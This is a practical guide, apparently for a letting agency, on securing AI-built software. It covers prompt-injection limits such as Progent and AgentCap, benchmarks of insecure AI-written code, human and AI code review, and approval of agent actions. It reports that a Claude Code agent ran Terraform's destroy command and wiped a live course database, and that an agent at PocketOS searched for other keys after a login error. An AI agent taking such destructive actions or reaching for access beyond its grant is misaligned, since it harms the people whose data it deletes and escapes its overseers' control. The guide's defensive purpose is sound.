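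The researchers tested Progent mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with attacks hidden in the material, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another set, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that the AI completed about as many tasks as before on both sets. These tests assumed a careless user who approved every change that loosened the rules. When a careful person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the rule changes needed approval.

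*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a stricter design with GPT-4o and a newer model, GPT-5.4. The AI must obtain a fresh permit for each action. In the paper's banking example, a permit to send money works once and expires after 30 seconds. The recipient's details must come from a trusted source, such as the user's request, so the AI can't pay someone who appears only in an incoming message. The researchers wrote the rules before the tests and didn't change them afterwards.

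The tests used 949 attacks and 97 attack-free tasks from AgentDojo, and 1,054 attacks and 51 attack-free tasks based on another set, InjecAgent. The table gives the results with and without the permits.

| Test and model | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 73.6% to 74.9% | Down 3.1 points |
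| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | 75.7% to 75.0% | Down 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% to 8.6% | 74.1% to 62.2% | Down 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% to 0% | 73.0% to 65.4% | Down 5.9 points |

The limits clearly reduced attacks, but with them in place GPT-5.4 completed about seven fewer of the 97 attack-free tasks on AgentDojo. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

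The two zeros should be read with some caution. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the rules had gaps, for instance where nobody had marked a field as untrusted. The same gaps were probably there for GPT-5.4, but it happened not to take the actions they would have allowed. Other attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to make it write something false, which a check on actions can't stop.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also retested Progent and found a larger loss of usefulness than its makers had reported. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it completed 68.0% of the attack-free tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap and about 81% with no limits. They explain that Progent's rules often blocked legitimate requests containing details that the language model hadn't expected. They were comparing a rival system with their own, but their explanation is plausible, since it is hard to write rules for tasks that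 nobody has seen.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of Progent. Its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make errors when they write them. Rules can also be too strict. In a customer-service example, AgentCap's checking tool found two contradictory rules that would have made the function for deleting a customer unusable.

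The agency's rules would be much simpler than those in the tests, because its AI feature does one job. If it sends standard replies, the main rule is that they go only to the tenant's address on file, and a developer can enforce this in a few lines of ordinary code. Before release, the developer can email the test copy a request to send the reply to a different address and confirm that the code blocks it.

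## What a review before release checks

Limits on access can't stop a coding agent from writing faulty code, so the agency also needs a review before release. A named person needs to do the review at a fixed point, work from a written list, and have the power to refuse the release.

At the agency, the named person is the owner, who isn't a programmer. She checks some items herself, gets written answers on the others from someone who can read code, and then decides. If the two developers are jointly responsible, each may assume that the other has looked.

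The review takes place after the developer finishes a version and before it goes onto the live system. The developer records the version number and releases exactly that version. If the developer changes anything afterwards, even a single line, someone has to recheck whatever the change could affect.

The reviewer works from a written list, because a busy reviewer may otherwise check only what they remember. They mark each item "yes", "no" or "don't know", and a "don't know" should hold up the release just as a "no" does.

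The power to refuse a release is easy to lose. If the agency has told 400 households that the new system starts on Monday, and the developer gets the final payment on release, both have a reason to approve it without a careful review. If automatic release is still on, refusing has no effect because the software is already live when the owner reviews it.

### Checks that don't replace a review

In a demonstration, the developer logs in, enters a sensible repair request and shows the owner the work order. This is a good way to check that the agency is getting what it ordered. But because the developer uses the software as intended, the demonstration doesn't show what an attacker could do by misusing it.

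Automated tests are small programs that run the software and compare its results with the expected ones. They are quick, and the developer can repeat them after every change, but they only cover cases someone thought of. If a coding agent writes both the software and its tests, it can miss the same case in both.

The developer can also ask an AI to look for faults in the code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had coding agents review faulty code that they had just written. The agents identified the fault in 69.9% of cases on average. All of the code was faulty, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code. An AI other than the one that wrote the code might also do better or worse. An AI check is cheap enough to be worth running, but it can't test for a rule that nobody has given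 it, such as that plumbers shouldn't see a landlord's private notes. People miss faults too, so a human review reduces the risk without removing it.

In action approval, a person consents to one act by an AI, such as sending one email. A release review covers code that may later handle thousands of emails, most of which nobody will look at individually.

### Why software that works can be unsafe

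The owner can see whether the software turns a tenant's email into a work order, but will find it much harder to see what the software would do for a stranger who types in a web address that no link leads to. Four of these hard-to-see faults are common.

A page may open without a login. For example, the developer may have hidden the link to a staff page from the public but forgotten to protect the page itself. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), which examined code by three recent Claude models, describes a file-upload program written by Claude Opus 4.8 that let people download files without logging in. One of the program's addresses returned every name and email.

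One customer may be able to see another's records because the software checks that a visitor has logged in but not which records that visitor is allowed to see.

Developers also leave keys in the code. If a key is in code that runs in the visitor's browser, any visitor can read it with the browser's built-in tools. A key in private code is less exposed, but anyone who obtains a copy of the code also gets the key.

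The last fault is missing access rules in the database. Some hosted databases let a visitor's browser query them directly, using a key that is meant to be public. This can be safe only if the developer has switched on rules that determine which records each user may read or change. Without those rules, the website looks the same, but a stranger may be able to use the public key to download the whole table of tenants.

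### A worked example with the tenants' records

Suppose the developer adds a page where tenants can log in and follow their repairs. On the test copy, an invented tenant called Maya reports a dripping tap. When she opens her request, the address in her browser ends in "/repairs/1041".

She changes the 1 at the end to a 2 and presses Enter. The page now shows the request from the flat downstairs, including a phone number and a note that the family is away until the 14th and has left a key under the blue flowerpot.

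The software checked that Maya had logged in, then fetched the repair whose number was in the address. It should have fetched repair 1042 only if that repair belonged to the tenant who was logged in. The fix is one extra condition, but the developer has to apply it everywhere the software shows, changes or deletes a repair, including any photos. Replacing the repair numbers with long random codes would make the addresses hard to guess, but anyone who got hold of a link could still open it.

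In this example, every function the agency ordered works. Tenants who only follow their own links will never notice the fault, and neither will the owner during a demonstration. She can find it in five minutes by creating two invented tenants, logging in as one and opening the other's web addresses. She can't tell whether the same condition is missing from requests the page sends in the background, so someone also has to read the code.

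### The RedAccess scan of May 2026

RedAccess, an Israeli security company, found many business apps that strangers could open. It was looking at software from "vibe coding", in which a person tells an AI what they want and accepts the result after reading little or none of the code. The search covered Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify, which people use to build or host such apps.

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that summarised WIRED's reporting, gives the fullest description of the method. Each of the four services hosted customers' apps on its own web domain by default. RedAccess searched Google and Bing for those domains along with other terms, and almost immediately found thousands of open apps.

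RedAccess counted about 380,000 publicly accessible items. Its own article, which The Hacker News (2026) published as a contributed piece, reports that about 5,000 of them "looked corporate" and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* agrees and puts the share at 40%. PPC Land describes the 5,000 as apps with virtually no security controls, of which close to 2,000 appeared to expose private data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that all 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, which is too high by a factor of more than two.

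Axios opened several of the apps itself. One showed a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers, and another internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. According to PPC Land, RedAccess said a small number of apps would have let a visitor take over as administrator and, in some cases, remove the existing administrators.

The platforms objected to much of this. Replit's Amjad Masad said that users choose whether their apps are public, and that it is "expected behavior" that people can open a public app. He also complained that RedAccess had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press. Lovable said the report it received had no web addresses or technical details to act on, and that an app's configuration is ultimately its creator's responsibility. Wix, which owns Base44, said that RedAccess had withheld the addresses and that owners had deliberately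 made two of the apps public. It added that it is easy to fake an app that seems to hold real data. Netlify didn't respond to Axios or WIRED.

RedAccess disputed Wix's account and showed WIRED anonymised messages in which Base44 users thanked the company for the warning. RedAccess also said it had contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that data had been exposed. WIRED could not confirm that the data it saw was real.

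The platforms are right that a public app is not in itself a security failure, since many apps are meant for the public. The platforms also say that owners chose to make their apps public, but Axios reports that some of the tools made apps public by default, so some owners may never have made that choice.

The scan can't show how often AI-built software is unsafe, because nobody knows how many private, well-protected apps it missed. It also missed apps that customers had moved to their own domains. RedAccess didn't compare the apps with reviewed apps or with apps written without AI, so the scan doesn't measure how much a review helps. RedAccess also sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity. Still, the cases Axios verified show that businesses do publish internal software without noticing. They could have found out by opening the address without logging in.

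### How often AI-written code has security faults

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often agents write unsafe code. In one of the newest, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real security faults, removed the code around each one and had coding agents write it again. Each fault became three tasks of different sizes, from a single function to a large part of the program, for a total of 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

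The six models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but much less of it was secure. Claude Fable 5 did best, producing code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks, while the others, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. A client who accepted all the working code would have accepted mostly insecure code.

These results don't show that three-quarters of AI-written software is unsafe, because every task came from a place where a real fault had occurred, and the researchers favoured difficult cases when they drew on public records of faults. The agents also had one attempt each, with no person involved. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* used four programming jobs that were more ordinary and found that actively insecure code was rare, though the count rose when the researchers searched the same files for a longer list of faults. In a program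 by Claude Fable 5, the longer search found a debugging tool that could have let outsiders run their own commands on the server.

Wu and colleagues also found that agents almost never prevented faults that depended on an unstated policy. For example, only the agency can decide whether a plumber may see a tenant's earlier repairs. Before the work begins, the owner should therefore write down who may see and change what, then use the same page in the review.

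General reminders about security seem to help less. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents 186 tasks from open-source projects. SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57.0% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 11.8%. Telling it exactly which type of fault to avoid raised that 11.8% only to 15.1%. In one task, its code for checking passwords worked, but small differences in response time could have revealed which usernames existed, a flaw the software's owner would not notice by using it.

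Security faults in existing code also make new ones more likely. Sun and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in projects where the existing code was either secure or insecure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when similar code nearby was insecure. The effect was much smaller in their 96 web application tasks, which are closer to the agency's system. Insecure neighbouring programs cut the share of correct and secure solutions in those tasks by 3.4% on average, compared with no neighbouring programs. Warning the agents about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it. If the repair page doesn't check who owns a record, the developer should add that check before asking the agent for a similar page for invoices.

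### Newer models and human programmers

Newer models do better in some respects. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of the SusVibes test. Three of its results from February and March 2026 come from the same agent, Claude Code, running different models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model in Claude Code | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
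|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |

The newer models completed far more tasks, so they produced more solutions that were secure. But the proportion of working code that was secure barely changed. Some other combinations of agent and model scored higher. Compagna (2026) reports for Endor Labs that some later results on this test were inflated, partly because agents had recalled the published fixes. The gap between working and secure code remained after correction.

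Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers 11 new models on 80 tasks. Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing security faults, so it benefits if the results look bad. The average pass rate across all the models it has tracked is 56%, compared with 55% in its first report. The best new model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). The models were tested without a coding agent's tools, human review or security guidance in the prompts.

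The average combines very different results for different types of fault. Veracode reports that models passed 83% of tests on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form, but only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which text from an outsider runs as a program in someone else's browser. The repair system displays tenants' emails to staff, so a reviewer should check for cross-site scripting first.

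An earlier test, *BaxBench* (2025), had 11 models build the server side of web applications in 392 tasks, and even the leading ones rarely produced correct and secure code. The newer tests use different tasks and scoring, so their percentages can't be compared to show a trend. Together, the tests suggest that the best models have improved but that their code still has too many faults for anyone to skip the review.

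It is unclear whether human programmers do better. SusVibes can't settle this, because Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks that people had first failed by writing insecure code. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) also places agents in situations where human developers introduced faults, which shows whether agents repeat people's mistakes but not whether agents or people make more of them. A fair comparison would give agents and people the same new tasks.

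TechTarget cites figures from Apiiro, a security company, showing that developers with AI help produced code three to four times faster and security findings at roughly ten times the rate. Some of that increase would come from the extra code alone, and a "finding" may be a scanner warning that turns out to be harmless. The agency should want the same review whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

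### A one-page review list

The owner and the code reader should work on the test copy, using invented tenants. The code reader should preferably be someone who didn't write the version under review, such as the developer's business partner. Settings can differ between the test copy and the live system, so straight after release the owner should repeat the first login check on the live system, and the developer should confirm that its database rules are on.

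| What must be true | How to check | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The agency has written down who may see and change what | Read the page and compare it with the finished software | Owner |
| Private pages need a login | Copy their addresses into a private browser window, which has no saved login | Owner |
| Tenants see only their own repairs | Log in as one invented tenant and open another's addresses | Owner for pages; code reader for background requests |
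| Ordinary staff can't use administrator pages | Log in as ordinary staff and open those addresses | Owner for pages; code reader for background requests |
| No keys or passwords are in the code, its history or anything sent to the browser | Run a secret scanner, then search by hand | Code reader |
| Database rules are on and match the agency's page | Read the rules and try to fetch another tenant's record directly | Code reader |
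| Text and files from outsiders can't run as commands | Read the code that stores and displays them, and try harmless examples | Code reader |
| Debugging tools are off on the live system | Read the settings for the live system | Code reader |
| Each AI has only the access on the agency's list | Compare the list with the providers' settings | Owner for the mailbox; code reader for the rest |
| A hostile email can't redirect a reply | Email the test copy a request to send the reply elsewhere | Owner |
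| The developer can restore the data and the previous version | Watch the developer restore both on the test copy | Owner |
| The reviewed version is the one going live | Compare the version numbers and read the list of changes | Code reader |
| Nothing goes live without the owner's approval | Check that automatic release is off | Code reader |

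## How many faults human reviewers find

A person who reads the agency's code before release will find some of its security faults and miss others. The best experiments on how many faults reviewers find used human-written code and were done before coding agents became common.

### Experiments with human reviewers

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known faults of three types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site. None of the developers found all seven. More experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate, so the agency shouldn't choose a reviewer by experience alone. Developers who reported more real faults also tended to report more false ones, so someone may have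 to separate the two in a good reviewer's list. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the researchers' view that manual review could be expensive and impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

Reviewers do much better when someone asks them to look for security faults. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 volunteers review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. Most of the volunteers had at least three years' professional experience. The researchers had put two faults in the code. The first was that the software copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into an error log when a database command failed. The second was that it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

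| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| An instruction to look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The 68% is 28 of 41 reviewers, and the paper misprints it as 61%. The paper also reports that reviewers who received the instruction were eight times more likely to find a fault, but this figure compares odds, and the chance of finding the MD5 fault roughly tripled.

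Reviewers who received no instruction often said they had concentrated on other things, such as the code's readability. Three said finding the MD5 fault wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security check. The developer's business partner could easily assume the same, so the owner should explicitly ask for a security review.

Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference. This is a problem for the agency, whose release review depends on a list, although groups of 35 to 41 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit. A checklist also can't supply the knowledge that an unqualified reviewer lacks. One reviewer considered the choice of MD5 and decided it was good. But many items on the agency's list require a test with a clear result, such as opening another tenant's web address, and the experiment didn't cover lists of that kind.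 The list is also still useful as a record of what someone has checked.

Even with the instruction, more than half of the reviewers missed the logged password. Ordinary reviewers might do worse, because the people who finished the experiment were probably more diligent than average. Of the 522 people who opened it, 357 never finished.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose one reviewer has a 0.4 chance of finding any given fault, slightly below the rates for instructed reviewers in the table, and so a 0.6 chance of missing it. If a second reviewer is equally good and works independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the chance that at least one finds it is 0.64. The next table extends this to more reviewers and to an application with seven faults.

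| Independent reviewers | Chance of finding a given fault | Chance of finding all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 64% | 4% |
| 3 | 78% | 18% |
| 5 | 92% | 57% |
| 9 | 99% | 93% |

A second reviewer is clearly worth having, but two reviewers will probably still miss at least one fault. A single reviewer at this level would find all seven faults about once in 600 attempts, so it isn't surprising that none of the 30 developers did.

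These figures are also too optimistic, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose that half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and that a reviewer has a 0.7 chance of finding each easy one and a 0.1 chance of finding each hard one. The average is still 0.4. Two reviewers would find 91% of the easy faults but only 19% of the hard ones, which is 55% overall instead of 64%. Nine reviewers would still miss 39% of the hard ones.

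Two reviewers may miss the same fault because neither knows about that kind of fault, or because both believe the same wrong explanation. If the developer tells both that the software checks who owns each repair, neither may look for the missing condition that let Maya see her neighbour's request. The second reviewer should therefore start without the first one's notes.

### An AI as the second reviewer

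In a two-person development firm, only one colleague can review the other's code, so the second reviewer will often be an AI tool. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested several such tools on 1,000 faults that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the faults before accepting the change, and the other half were discovered only afterwards. The AI tools reviewed each original change without being told that it contained a fault, and the researchers counted the fault as found if it was among the tool's top five findings.

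The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the faults. Its reviews cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%, so older results may understate what today's tools can do. For example, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review function often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting and commented mostly on minor matters such as style and typing errors.

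Opus 5 found 79.6% of the faults that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed, so faults that are hard for people seem to be somewhat harder for the AI too. Together, the human reviewers and the AI caught 82.1% of the faults. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have caught about 86%. The human reviewers alone caught 50%, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed faults, so that figure doesn't measure how good people are at reviewing.

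The test covered faults of every kind. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) looked only at security faults, and two AI set-ups found 73.8% and 81.5% of the same 260. Based on the paper's counts, the two together found about 86%, but they would have found 95% if their misses were independent. Both missed the same 37 faults, about three times as many as chance alone would predict. Buying a second AI reviewer therefore adds less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

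False alarms are harder to measure. The same researchers also ran the tools on versions of the code with the known fault fixed. Claude Opus 5.5 still reported at least one problem in 85.3% of these, and OpenAI's Codex Security in 54.3%. These percentages are not false-alarm rates, because the code could contain other faults and some of the reports may have been correct. But Opus 5.5 averaged 2.6 findings on the faulty versions and 2.2 on the fixed ones, so the owner can't tell from the number of findings whether the software is safe. Someone who can read code has to go through them.

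Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on faults that weren't visible in the changed lines. They also did up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases, partly because finding the faults there more often required knowledge of the project. The developer should therefore give the AI reviewer the agency's page on who may see and change what. Some of the tools also accepted misleading descriptions or comments in the code. If the coding agent has written "access already checked" above a function that checks nothing, the AI reviewer may take that as true.

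The combined figure of 82.1% assumes that people still find everything they would have found alone, which may not be true. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews changed where the experts looked. The experts found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

### What AI does to the reviewers' workload

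Coding agents also give human reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it means adding it to the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

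By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that it raised the number per developer by a factor of 1.46. Total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

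The company kept up mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

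The merge rate dropped only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden rise in changes bad enough for someone to notice and undo.

The revert data are much weaker evidence about security, because nobody reverts a fault they haven't noticed, such as the one on the tenants' repair page. He and colleagues caution that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that reverts can shrink as a share simply because the total has grown. Their data also exclude defects that nobody reverted and code that will be hard to maintain later.

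This was one company with generous AI budgets, and the researchers regard its gains in output as an upper bound. A two-person developer may not double its output, but if it does, it can't add reviewers to match, so each partner would have twice as much of the other's code to read.

### Whether people check less carefully over time

Reviewers may also relax as they get used to AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code in open-source projects in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. The AI-written changes didn't get smaller over this time, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects went down.

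Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers fell into a habit of approving as their workload grew. Part of their evidence is that reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the coding agents received updates during the period. The study has no measure of the code's quality, so it can't show how much of the change came from carelessness and how much from justified trust. People who have to approve an AI's actions one after another may tire in a similar way.

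People may check code less carefully if an AI has already approved it. Yu and colleagues studied a different situation, in which an AI had written the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals grew as automated reviews spread, but the workload also doubled, which alone could explain the increase. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, among the effects on reviewers that controlled studies should still investigate.

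Without waiting for the answer, the agency can take the easy precaution of having the developer run the AI reviewer first and fix what it finds. The human reviewer then reads the corrected code and records their own findings before seeing the AI's report.

### Amazon and the sign-off by senior engineers

According to press reports in 2026, Amazon began to require a senior engineer's sign-off for some AI-assisted changes. The details of this rule are uncertain, and it is unclear whether it has prevented any faults. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes the outages at Amazon that year but doesn't mention the rule.

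Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for the outages. In March 2026, after a series of failures in its website and app, it held a meeting that news reports called a "deep dive". A spokesperson told Fortune that it was a regular weekly operations meeting. Amazon has also said that only one incident involved AI and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". An engineering team had made an error, Amazon said, and the company's systems had let it spread further than they should have. But CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone removed this reference before the meeting.

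These accounts partly disagree about causes, but both are compatible with a sign-off rule. If an engineer's error can have wide effects, a second person's approval is reasonable whether or not an AI wrote the change. Amazon's statement also suggests that better limits on what one team's mistake could affect would have helped, and a sign-off doesn't provide those.

### When a review is only a formality

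The person signing off may be too tired to read the code or unable to understand it. If they approve it anyway, others will trust the software more than they should. An Amazon engineer told Nolan anonymously that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, described AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's database.

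The objection is right about some reviews. If the agency's owner signed a statement that the code was secure, that would be no evidence that it was, so she has to base her approval on her own tests and the code reader's written answers. Tiredness in a qualified reviewer is a different problem, which the developer can reduce by changing how the work reaches the reviewer.

Small changes are easier to review. Yang and colleagues found this for AI reviewers, and they cite earlier research that found the same for people. AI may make changes larger. At the company in He's study, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. To keep changes small, the developer can ask the coding agent for one function at a time and have the partner read each one as it is finished. This matters most for the first release because it contains the whole system, and a partner who first sees it all just before launch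 can do little more than skim it.

The reviewer also needs a short, specific request. A partner asked to "check that a tenant can't open, change or delete another tenant's repair" knows what to look for, whereas one asked to "have a look at this" may comment on the code's layout. The experiment by Braz and colleagues supports asking reviewers to look specifically for security problems, but not giving them a longer list of things to check.

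Automated scans should come first, so that the reviewer can concentrate on faults the scans miss. Code that passes a scan still needs human review, because scanners can miss many faults. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested the scanner CodeQL on samples of AI-written code. CodeQL found about a third of the known faults, and about two-thirds of its reports were correct. In a comparison on an open-source medical records system, however, scanning the code found more faults than any of three other methods, two of which relied on people attacking the software by hand.

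The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the code, because people reading their own work tend to see what they meant to write. A developer who only gave the coding agent its instructions has the same problem, and will probably overlook any rule that those instructions left out.

The developer can also test the review by having one partner put a known fault into the test copy, such as a staff page that opens without a login, to see whether the other finds it. Finding one fault proves little, since the next may be harder, but a reviewer who misses several is probably approving code without reading it. The partner who planted the fault needs to record it and remove it before the release.

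## Approving single actions by an AI

A release review happens once per version, but a coding agent can do harm at any point in its work, and the AI feature acts every day after the release. Action approval adds a check at these times by requiring a person's consent to a particular action. For example, the coding agent might ask for approval to run a command that deletes a folder, or the AI feature might ask a staff member for approval to send a work order.

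Review before release and approval of single actions cannot replace each other. The repair system could pass its release review and still send a plumber to the wrong flat because a tenant's email was unclear. A coding agent's command can delete data or expose a password, and the person reviewing the code would see no trace of it.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so these percentages may not hold for developers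 in general. Still, the agency's owner should ask about commands separately from code review.

### The deletion of the DataTalks.Club course site

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free online courses in data and software skills. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move the website of a new project to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Within about an hour, the agent had destroyed the live course site, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post on his newsletter alexeyondata, and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

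The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists what it has already built. Grigorev had recently changed laptops and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if the course site didn't exist.

He could have prevented the deletion at several points:

1. He chose to manage the new site in the same Terraform set-up as the course site, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep them separate.
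2. Terraform planned to create about a hundred items, when he expected five or six. The agent was already creating them because he had switched off its permission requests. He stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file to the new laptop. The agent put this file in place of the new one, and he didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish. The command removes everything in the state file, which now described the live course site. He thought the proposal made sense and let it run.

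Grigorev did approve the last step, but he believed he was approving the removal of duplicates. Terraform normally lists what it will remove and waits for someone to type "yes". According to his timeline, the command ran with an auto-approve option, which skips that confirmation. The list would have included the course database.

The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his account. AWS restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion. As at PocketOS, the customer recovered the data only because the supplier had a copy he didn't know about.

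Grigorev then stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands, and he now reads every plan and carries out every deletion himself. He switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared storage, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't control. He told Rootly that he had also given the new site its own Terraform project but kept a single AWS account, because separate accounts seemed excessive for one person. The agency's developer is almost as small an operation, but has less excuse for accepting the risk of a single account because the data belongs to a client's tenants.

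Nearly every detail comes from Grigorev himself. He teaches Terraform and blames his own decisions, so he had little reason to invent an embarrassing story.

### Why asking about every action fails

Grigorev had switched off the permission requests, and many other developers do the same. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a developer who approves them all unread will almost always be right and will save time on each one, so the habit can become well established before it does any harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls this "approval fatigue".

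Anthropic has published its own figures on the problem in articles promoting features that reduce the number of permission requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a proposal for a whole piece of work.

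An experiment in the August article gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with the agent on a coding task. Partway through, the experiment replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a developer with a client's data at stake might refuse more often. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been people who click quickly, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

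One remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off space like the one the agency's developer set up, where it needs permission only to reach something outside. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't show how many accidents sandboxing prevented.

Another remedy is to have a second AI check each action. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it caught 83%. It is meant, for example, to block an agent from searching for other keys after a login error, as the agent at PocketOS did. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes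 to live systems themselves. The agency's developer could reasonably use such a check for routine work on the test copy.

### Choosing the acts that need approval

The agency can choose which actions need approval by asking whether staff can undo each one, whom it affects and how much harm a mistake could do. The AI can freely take actions that staff can easily reverse and that affect nobody outside the office. Actions that are hard to reverse but could do only slight harm should go into a log that someone reads. All other actions need a person's approval.

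The table sorts eight acts by the coding agent and the repair system.

| Act | Can the agency undo it? | Who is affected, and at what cost | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
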